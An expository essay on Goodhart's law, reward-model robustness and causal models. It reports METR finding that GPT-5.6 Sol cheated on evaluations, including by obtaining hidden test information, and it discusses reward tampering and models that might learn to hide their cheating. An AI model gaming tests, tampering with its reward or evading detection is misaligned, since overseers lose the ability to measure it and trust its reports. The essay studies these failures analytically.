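Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to stop reward models from relying on features such as length. Each uses a causal diagram in which some features of an answer determine its quality and others, called spurious, are only correlated with quality. The methods differ in whether they change the features or only remove a statistical dependence, and in who decides which features are spurious.

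*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, the method that comes closest to an experiment. Crome is built on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers so that one attribute becomes better or worse and the rest changes as little as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

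Crome attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, rather than editing length or other spurious features directly. Both answers are useless for that question, so the reward model learns that differences in their length or style shouldn't matter. If making an answer clearer also made it longer, the original and edited answers can appear again under an unrelated question, where the longer one is not labelled better.

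The language model's list of attributes defines quality, and the method treats any attribute not on the list as spurious. Srivastava and colleagues present this as an advantage, because nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. But the list also determines the labels on the edited pairs. If it included an attribute that readers don't value, the edits would train the reward model to give higher scores for that attribute.

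The Crome paper's mathematical analysis assumes that spurious features are not effects of the causal ones. This assumption often fails for length, because an explanation may need more words to be complete, and the paper acknowledges elsewhere that influence can run in both directions. A version of Crome trained without the tied pairs did worse than every version that had them, so the edits are not sufficient on their own.

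### Comparing an answer with its question

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CARP, based on the idea that one should be able to infer the question from a good answer. CARP trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from the answer, and uses the size of the decoder's error as an additional signal in training the reward model. The decoder is trained on 20,000 questions with four answers each, so that differences in style between answers to the same question tend to average out.

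CARP doesn't change any answers during this training. It is based on the assumption that spurious features are statistically independent of the question, so the researchers have decided in advance that any feature that carries no information about the question is spurious. The assumption fails for length, because some questions call for long answers and length then carries information about the question. Refusals present the opposite problem, because a refusal is often the right answer to a harmful request even though it doesn't do what the request asks. CARP made the reward models less accurate on safety questions, even though Lu and colleagues switched the signal off in extreme cases.

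Both papers used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The score is the percentage of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and the table averages four categories of question equally. Both papers also compared their methods with RRM, an earlier method that adds training examples designed to weaken the link between spurious features and preference. All the models are versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 or 9 billion parameters.

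| Method | Model size | Ordinary reward model | RRM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome, scoring answers in pairs | 9 billion | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Crome, scoring answers singly | 9 billion | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| CARP | 9 billion | 83.1 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| CARP | 2 billion | 75.5 | 75.5 | 76.6 |

With every pair counted equally, CARP raised the larger model from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent, compared with 85.9 for RRM. On the smaller model, RRM scored 75.5 per cent and CARP 74.5. The ordinary reward models in the second and third rows have the same base and the same kind of scoring but different training data, and they differ by four points, which is more than either new method's advantage over RRM in those rows.

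RewardBench tests selection, because it has reward models rank existing answers. Tests that rewrite answers are more informative about causes. On a benchmark that alters answers without changing their meaning, Crome outperformed its rivals on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Lu and colleagues had a language model lengthen good answers and then shorten them again. A reward model unaffected by length should score 50 per cent when comparing the two versions. The ordinary model scored 24.6 per cent and CARP 48.0 per cent. In another test, the ordinary model rated an answer that stayed on topic above one that drifted in only 50 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for CARP.

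### Separating features inside the reward model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, which splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from the first part only. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. A penalty also limits how much information the first part can hold.

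This removes a statistical dependence without intervening on any feature of an answer. Nobody lists the spurious features, so the preference data determine which information goes into the part labelled causal. That is a weakness in cases like Fokoué's simulation, where length helps to predict preference. A procedure that keeps whatever predicts preference may therefore keep length in the causal part.

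The experimental results are more encouraging than this argument would lead us to expect. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones in their dialogue data, so the phrase became a good predictor of preference. They then tested the reward models on answers in which the phrase appeared equally often on both sides. Compared with training on unaltered data, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. This was an intervention, because the researchers inserted the phrase themselves, but it tested only one simple feature.

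They only sorted existing answers to mathematics problems by length and compared average scores. CausalRM's averages hardly varied, while the other reward models tended to give longer answers lower scores. But in the length example, a score that measured content perfectly would have a correlation of 0.5 with length, because informative answers really are longer. A flat line is therefore the wrong target. Removing the correlation would require the score C − 0.5L, which falls whenever someone adds words, so length would affect the score even though the two were uncorrelated.

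Yang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a system on mathematics problems. They compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and two other methods, GoalRM and InfoRM, that try to improve a reward model's internal representation. Before this training, the system correctly answered 66.9 per cent of the familiar kinds of problem.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Correct final answers after training (%) |
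|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 |

InfoRM ranked pairs almost as accurately as the ordinary reward model, but training on its scores made the system much worse. During training, InfoRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell. The small difference in ranking accuracy did not predict the 20-point difference in results after training. CausalRM did best on both measures, although its advantage over GoalRM after training was only 1.5 points.

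Other methods begin with a list of features to measure. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), these include length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question. The list makes the researchers' decisions easy to inspect, but it can't protect against features nobody thought of. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts optimisation pressure elsewhere. That argument fits the switching Beigi and colleagues observed after they closed some weaknesses in their tests.

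### Tampering with the reward

A padded answer gets a high score from a reward model that is working as designed. A system might also interfere with the process that produces the reward, which is a form of metric manipulation. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse this possibility in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* using causal influence diagrams. These are causal diagrams in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others are the quantities it tries to maximise.

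A system can tamper with its reward function or with the function's input. Suppose a heating system is rewarded when a thermometer reads the temperature that the occupants chose. It could tamper with the input by warming the thermometer, or with the function by changing the chosen temperature. In either case, the system's decision can cause the reward without making the room comfortable.

Everitt and colleagues ask when such a path gives the agent an instrumental goal, meaning a reason to tamper in order to get more reward. They describe design principles that remove the reason for each kind of tampering and can be combined to prevent both. The diagram makes the designer consider paths that may not appear in any records, because a system that has never tampered with its reward leaves no evidence of what would happen if it did.

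### One model, two time horizons

Test scores for finished models raise the same difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The number of tasks passed is a proxy for the goal, which is the ability to do such work.

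When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup. It counts as cheating any attempt to do better by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

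| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR counts cheating as failure in its standard method, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

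METR would like to know how often the model would have succeeded if cheating had been impossible, which is a question about an intervention on the test environment. Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on the other three. Its success rate without cheating could be anything from 40 per cent, if it would have failed the three it cheated on, to 70 per cent, if it would have solved them. Leaving those three out gives 57 per cent, which is right only if they were about as hard for the model as the others. METR can't work out the rate from the recorded results, but it could measure it by repairing the faults and running the tasks again.

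METR thinks that the wording of the tasks and instructions can also influence how often a model cheats, so two versions of a test could rank models differently even if the models' abilities were the same. To judge GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, METR relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

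METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests the developer would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If a later model showed much less of it, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. The number of detected cheating attempts is itself a proxy, and it falls if training makes a model cheat less or makes its cheating harder to find.

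## Which failures need a causal model, and what a causal model can miss

METR could describe GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating once it had the records of each attempt, but nobody could have predicted from a table of earlier scores what the model would do on a new test with different faults. Other proxy failures are also easy to describe afterwards but hard to predict for an action nobody has tried. How well people can do either depends on how much they know about the proxy and the goal.

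### Three descriptions of a proxy

A school's records of marks and knowledge give it one joint distribution. If the school has also tried several policies on randomly chosen classes, it has one distribution for each policy. A causal model generates such a family of distributions from its equations.

A family covers only the policies that someone has tried. Suppose a system has ten yes-or-no variables, and a policy can set each to yes, set it to no or leave it alone. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible policies. A correct causal model predicts the results of all of them from ten equations.

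The family already contains causal information, even without a diagram, because the school chose the policies at random. Records from before and after a single policy change are weaker evidence, since something else may have changed at the same time.

A family is always enough to describe a failure after it has happened. For example, anyone who has measured both marks and knowledge can report that altering the register raised only the marks. Predicting the result of an untried action requires more than a family, unless the action only selects from existing cases.

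*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of causal model. Causal graphical models give each variable's probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values, while structural models compute each variable with an equation. A graphical model is enough to predict the effects of interventions, but working out what would have happened in a particular case requires a structural model.

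### Testing each kind of failure

The table applies this distinction to Manheim and Garrabrant's kinds of failure.

| Failure | What someone needs to state it afterwards | What someone needs to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The original joint distribution | The original joint distribution |
| Extremal, relation too simple | A joint distribution that covers extreme cases | Extreme cases, or the correct formula |
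| Extremal, change of regime | A joint distribution that covers both regimes | Cases beyond the boundary, or knowledge of what changes there |
| Causal, shared cause | Distributions with and without the action | The size of the shared cause's effects on proxy and goal |
| Causal, intermediary | Distributions with and without the action | Whether the intermediary affects the goal |
| Causal, metric manipulation | Distributions with and without the action | Whether the proxy affects the goal |
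| Adversarial | Distributions with and without the agent's response | The agent's aims, options and costs, and the effects of what it does |

Regressional failure needs no causal model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat and recommends "just use Bayes", which here means calculating the expected goal from the score. Even a mistaken causal model does little harm. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a regulator who overlooks an additional cause of the metric. For example, an employer might think that a test score is skill plus luck, when reading speed also raises it. If skill has variance 1, reading speed 0.5 and luck 0.5625, the expected skill is 0.48 times the score, not the 0.64 that the employer would calculate by accounting only for luck. But an employer who had measured how scores and skill vary together would get 0.48 without considering reading speed.

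*Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. In the earlier example where G = M − 0.05M², anyone with records of cases near M = 20 would see the curve. Someone without those records could know that M causes G, write the structural equation G := 0.9M, and still make the same wrong prediction as before. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology* accordingly classes extremal failures as errors about a function rather than about the structure of the causal diagram.

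It is less clear whether predicting a failure caused by a change of regime requires a causal model. If no recorded case lies beyond the boundary, the joint distribution contains no information about what happens there. An engineer who knows how a wind gauge works can still predict that it will read too low in a hurricane. That knowledge is causal, even though the failure involves no intervention, but records of similar gauges in earlier hurricanes would support the same prediction equally well.

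Predicting the three causal failures requires causal knowledge because, as Bareinboim and colleagues proved, passive records don't in general determine the effects of interventions. But the failures require different amounts of it. To predict that altering the register won't teach anyone mathematics, a school only needs to know that the register doesn't affect knowledge. To predict the result of making students memorise model answers, it needs to know whether what students write in the exam affects their knowledge or only reflects it. To predict the benefit of training study skills, it needs to know how much those skills improve learning. If the school has already tried the same training on randomly chosen classes, it can use that result instead of a causal model.

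Adversarial failure involves the other kinds of failure, but predicting it also requires predicting how someone else will behave. If the employer knew which applicants a recruitment agency would send, it could calculate their expected skill by ordinary conditioning. But the agency chooses its rule for selecting applicants because the employer uses the test, so the employer can't learn that rule from the original pool of applicants. It needs a causal model in which its choice of metric affects what the agency does.

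Identifying the kind of failure can take more information than telling that one occurred. Gao and colleagues remarked that, in reward models, a causal failure can look like a regressional one.

### Was this score manipulated?

An employer who sees one suspiciously high test score may want to know whether anybody interfered, for example by leaking the answers. Suppose that applicants' scores without help follow a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that having the answers adds 2.5 to a score. If 1 per cent of applicants had the answers, an applicant who scored 3 has about a 45 per cent chance of being one of them. The employer can calculate this by ordinary conditioning, using only records of how often leaks occur and what scores they produce.

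The other question is counterfactual: would the applicant have scored as highly without the answers? *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that such questions are about the past, unlike most questions about interventions, which are about the future.

With a structural model, we can calculate what an applicant who had the answers would have scored without them. Let M be an applicant's actual score and S the score they would get without help, and let L be 1 if they had the answers and 0 if they didn't. The model is M := S + 2.5L. If an applicant had the answers and scored 4, then S must be 1.5. Changing L to 0 while keeping S at 1.5 gives a score of 1.5.

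This calculation requires more than the effects of interventions. Suppose a school gives leaked answers to a random half of its students, and 60 per cent of that half pass, compared with 40 per cent of the other half. The table shows two populations that would produce these results.

| Type of student | Share if the answers never cause a failure | Share if they sometimes do |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with or without the answers | 40% | 0% |
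| Passes only with the answers | 20% | 60% |
| Passes only without the answers | 0% | 40% |
| Fails with or without the answers | 40% | 0% |

Suppose that in a school's experiment, 60 per cent of students pass a test with the answers and 40 per cent pass without them. Two different populations could produce these rates. In the first, the answers never cause a failure, so a student who had the answers and passed has a one in three chance of being someone who would have failed without them. In the second, every student passes either only with the answers or only without them, so a student who had the answers and passed would certainly have failed without them. Students might pass only without the answers if they would otherwise have worked the problems out for themselves but trusted a sheet that contained mistakes. Repeating the experiment can't show which population the school has, because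 the pass rates are the same in both.

Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy* says that researchers can compute such probabilities only if they have the structural equations or know some of their properties. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) likewise says that counterfactuals about individual cases require a fully specified causal model, and studies what researchers can still learn without one. Here, the experiment shows that the probability is between one third and 1. If we assume that the answers never cause a failure, it is exactly one third.

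Counterfactual questions about groups can be easier to answer. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of how people who received one treatment would have fared under another. Suppose half of the students buy the answers, and half of those who don't buy them pass. If a separate trial shows that 40 per cent of all students would pass without the answers, then 30 per cent of the buyers would have passed without them, because 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 40. This calculation needs passive records and an experiment, but no structural equations.

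The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected to drawing any line between interventions and counterfactuals. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports his criticism and draws the line in a slightly different place, between statements about interventions alone and statements that combine intervention with conditioning on observations. The question about the student combines the two, because answering it requires conditioning on the student having had the answers and passed, and then intervening to take the answers away.

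Software sometimes allows an experiment that is impossible with students. A developer may be able to repair the fault in the test and restart an AI system from the same saved state with the same random numbers, so that the noise terms stay the same and only the fault changes. The new run then shows what would have happened in that particular case, if everything else the system interacts with is also repeatable.

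### A proxy that really does contribute to the goal

In the thermometer example and the common-cause model of homework, raising the proxy had no effect on the goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a proxy that always contributes to the goal but can still do harm when someone maximises it.

In one model, the state s of the world consists of L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility U, which is the goal, increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot gradually changes the state to maximise a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

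In their example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system treats the two attributes in each pair equally:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
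|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but utility ends below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could improve the proxy by lowering a missing attribute further and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

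This failure arises because resources are limited. It involves no hidden common cause, and every arrow between an attribute and utility points towards utility. From the starting state, the usual intervention would set revenue and engagement to 7.1 and leave the other attributes at 6, but the squares of the attributes would then add up to more than 100, so no such state exists. A causal model of the system therefore also needs a variable for the allocation of resources, which raises some attributes only by lowering others.

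The failure also doesn't require an intervention. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, neither attribute can be negative, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If someone picks feasible states uniformly at random, happiness and utility have a correlation of about 0.63. Average utility is about 5.1 among states with x = 3.7, but at the largest feasible x, about 4.25, y must be 0, so utility is also about 4.25. Someone who selected the happiest of these states would see an extremal failure, and could have predicted it from the complete joint distribution.

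Neth also considers a proxy that doesn't affect utility at all. Suppose we care only about x and use y as the proxy because the two are correlated. If they compete for the same resources, maximising y drives x to its minimum. Neth suggests this as one explanation for why correlations disappear under optimisation.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which an agent spends too long on a means to its goal. The agent can stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards the final goal, or it can move on, collect a large reward, M, and then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose that reaching the final goal and returning takes 1,000 steps, so the reward averages M/1,000 per step. If the proxy also gives M/20 for each step spent in the intermediate state, staying there earns 50 times as much, so the agent never reaches the final goal,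 even though the intermediate state leads to it.

### When is an incomplete proxy harmful?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually become arbitrarily harmful. Their condition is that, for every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 or has utility below u. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, optimisation eventually pushes utility down to u or below, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough.

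Neth's example meets the condition if we ignore the lower limits. Happiness can't exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32, however little beauty there is. Maximising happiness would give a utility of about −5.7 if beauty could fall to −10, and about −95.7 if it could fall to −100. Neth contrasts this with a case where x + y can be at most 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit taken from x then allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility as was lost, so optimising the proxy does no harm.

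Neth argues that the condition is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm under the lower limits that actually apply. If beauty can't fall below 0, for example, someone who starts at x = 2 and y = 2 and maximises happiness raises utility from 4 to 4.25. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function that has a lower limit. Rescaling utility to lie between 0 and 1 would violate the condition without changing how states rank.

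The recommender example supports the first criticism. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it meets their condition for guaranteed harm, but their theorem requires resource use to increase with every attribute. In the example, resource use depends on the square of diversity, so pushing diversity below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them. Maximising the proxy would therefore leave diversity at 0, and utility would stop falling at 14.1.

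Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute missing from the proxy starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state in which this attribute is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Someone who starts at x = 3 and y = 3 has a utility of 6. The best state without beauty has a utility of 4.25, so the condition holds and maximising happiness does harm. If they start at x = 2 and y = 2, the condition fails.

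Because the optimiser drives missing attributes to their minimum, assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it is meant to explain. Actual Balance is still useful because it replaces a question about infinite losses with one that people can sometimes answer, such as whether a department would be worse off than it is now if its papers had no significance at all. Neth acknowledges that the result concerns only the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins.

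The remedies also depend on trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the missing attributes constant, which in the recommender example would stop the process at a utility of 19.5. They also suggest changing the proxy regularly according to each attribute's sensitivity, the utility it adds per unit of resources. Combining the two methods reaches the best feasible state. Neth objects that a designer who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy, and considers stopping when things get worse. But things can get worse for reasons unrelated to the optimisation, so the designer would need to know what caused the decline.

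### Disputes about the categories

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's original scheme, argues that regressional failure doesn't belong under Goodhart's law. If taller people are better at basketball on average, height is an imperfect measure of ability, and choosing players by height doesn't make it a worse one. The essay would reserve Goodhart's name for failures beyond the error to expect from an imperfect correlation.

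*Constructing Goodhart* similarly argues that noise doesn't produce a Goodhart effect without much more substantive assumptions, because choosing a higher score still improves the goal on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results with heavy-tailed noise show that one such assumption is about the shape of the noise and needn't involve causes.

In the normal example, the expected goal is the same multiple of the score however strict the selection, but the correlation within the selected group falls. Whether this counts as a "collapse" under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition depends on whether "relationship" means the multiple or the correlation. This choice doesn't affect the prediction, but it matters for the argument about causal models, because excluding regressional failure from Goodhart's law removes the clearest case in which correlation is enough.

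Mateusz includes regressional failure but describes it causally, as an intervention that affects the measure directly as well as through the goal. This description also fits selection if we treat the choice of applicant as the intervention, because a different applicant brings different luck as well as different skill. The employer can still predict the result from the joint distribution across applicants, so it doesn't change the conclusion in the table.

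*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* points out a different problem with the category of adversarial failure, which is defined in terms of agents while the other kinds have statistical definitions. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had already acknowledged in their paper that the category needed more work. He added that every failure involving several agents is also one that a single agent could produce, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

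*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) therefore separates how a failure happens (its mechanism) from why it happens. The mechanisms are regressional, extremal, tampering (the agent changes the relation between proxy and goal) and generalisation (something else changes it). An agent can produce any of them naively, while honestly pursuing the proxy, or adversarially, while pursuing a conflicting goal of its own. This fits the table, where predicting an adversarial failure requires a model of the agent as well as whatever the failure's mechanism requires. The paper leaves open whether anyone can reliably tell naive from adversarial cases.

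### Unknown diagrams and ambiguous actions

A causal model can predict the effects of untried actions only if its diagram is right, and there are many possible diagrams. Five variables allow 29,281 diagrams without loops, and ten allow more than four billion billion. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that working out causal structure inherently takes a lot of computation and data. He thinks even randomised trials are not enough unless researchers test every combination of factors, and ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. When a commenter questioned the claim about computation, Manheim acknowledged that complexity theory was outside his expertise, but his point about data doesn't depend on complexity theory.

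Manheim also doubts that designing AI systems to minimise their impact would solve the problem, because a system would estimate its impact with the same mistaken model it used to choose the action. He mentions a policy of killing birds that eat crops. Someone who doesn't know that the birds also eat insect pests will underestimate both the harm to the harvest and the policy's impact.

Even a correct diagram may leave out variables that matter, as the nail factory in *Constructing Goodhart* shows. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 nails worth 1 each. It can double its output either by doubling its machines or by using moulds half the size. With twice the machines, it makes 2,000 nails worth 2,000 in total. With the smaller moulds, it also makes 2,000 nails, but if each is worth a quarter as much, they are worth only 500 in total.

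A diagram with the single arrow "number → value" is correct, because more nails of the same kind are worth more. But it gives no definite answer for do(number = 2,000), because the result depends on how the factory makes the extra nails. A randomised experiment that gave some factories more machines would confirm that a higher number raises value, but it would be just as misleading about what happens when a factory changes its moulds. To predict the effects of both changes, the diagram must include the machines, the moulds and the size of the nails. Choosing these variables therefore requires some idea of what the factory's managers might do.

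The diagram isn't enough by itself either, because the effect of an action can also depend on the starting point. *Constructing Goodhart* notes that if a factory starts with a mould chosen at random, the nails may be far too big, and a smaller mould would then improve both their number and their size. Switching to a smaller mould does harm in a factory that already makes nails of a sensible size, even though the diagram has the same arrows.

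Many proxies are composites like this. HDL cholesterol, national income and a reward model's score can all rise in several ways, with different consequences. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a review on his blog, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), doubts that the do operator makes sense as a general construct. His doubt is justified for a composite proxy unless someone specifies which components the action changes. Gelman also observes that the book's causal models are qualitative, so they show whether one variable affects another but not how much. A qualitative model is enough to predict that altering the register won't teach anyone, but not to find the best number of nails.

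### Feedback and missing paths

The models used so far contain no loops, but marks can affect later learning. Suppose a good mark encourages a student to work harder. Let K be the student's knowledge this term, measured from their usual level, and let the mark M normally equal K. Next term's knowledge is 0.5K + 0.4M. If a teacher adds 1 to the mark once, knowledge is 0.4 higher next term, and the gain then shrinks by a tenth each term. If the teacher sets M to 1 every term, knowledge settles at 0.8. A diagram with only the arrow K → M would predict no effect on knowledge in either case.

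The usual solution is to use separate variables for each term, so that this term's mark affects next term's knowledge and the arrows no longer form a loop. But the modeller must then know how quickly the effects occur and how long the intervention lasts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that tests run before an algorithm is deployed can miss the nonlinear dynamics that appear once it starts changing its environment.

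An action can also make a variable matter when it didn't before. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* describes an agent that distributes a fixed amount of resources among N people and receives the average amount per person as its reward. While N is fixed, the agent can ignore it. If the agent can change N, it gets the highest reward by reducing the population to one person and giving that person everything. A designer's model that treated N as constant would be correct until the agent gained control of N.

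Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology* distinguishes non-interference failures, like the windmill developer's, from two other ways a causal model can go wrong. In a learning failure, the model was wrong from the start. In a transfer failure, it was right when someone learned it, but the world had changed by the time they acted. Each of the three can affect the model's arrows, equations or noise distributions, which gives nine kinds of error. If a school acts on marks, only experiments that include that action, or something very like it, are likely to reveal a non-interference failure in advance.

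In the dispute over the windmills, Mateusz argued that a complete diagram would already contain any arrow that an action seems to add. But it may be impossible to draw such a diagram in advance. In the comments on *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim describes a person who asks an AI system for a glass of water. The system knows of both ordinary water and heavy water (which contains a heavier form of hydrogen), and decides to supply equal amounts of each. Heavy water is harmful in such quantities, though the effects would not appear for months. The person didn't think to specify the kind of water because every glass they had ever drunk was ordinary water.
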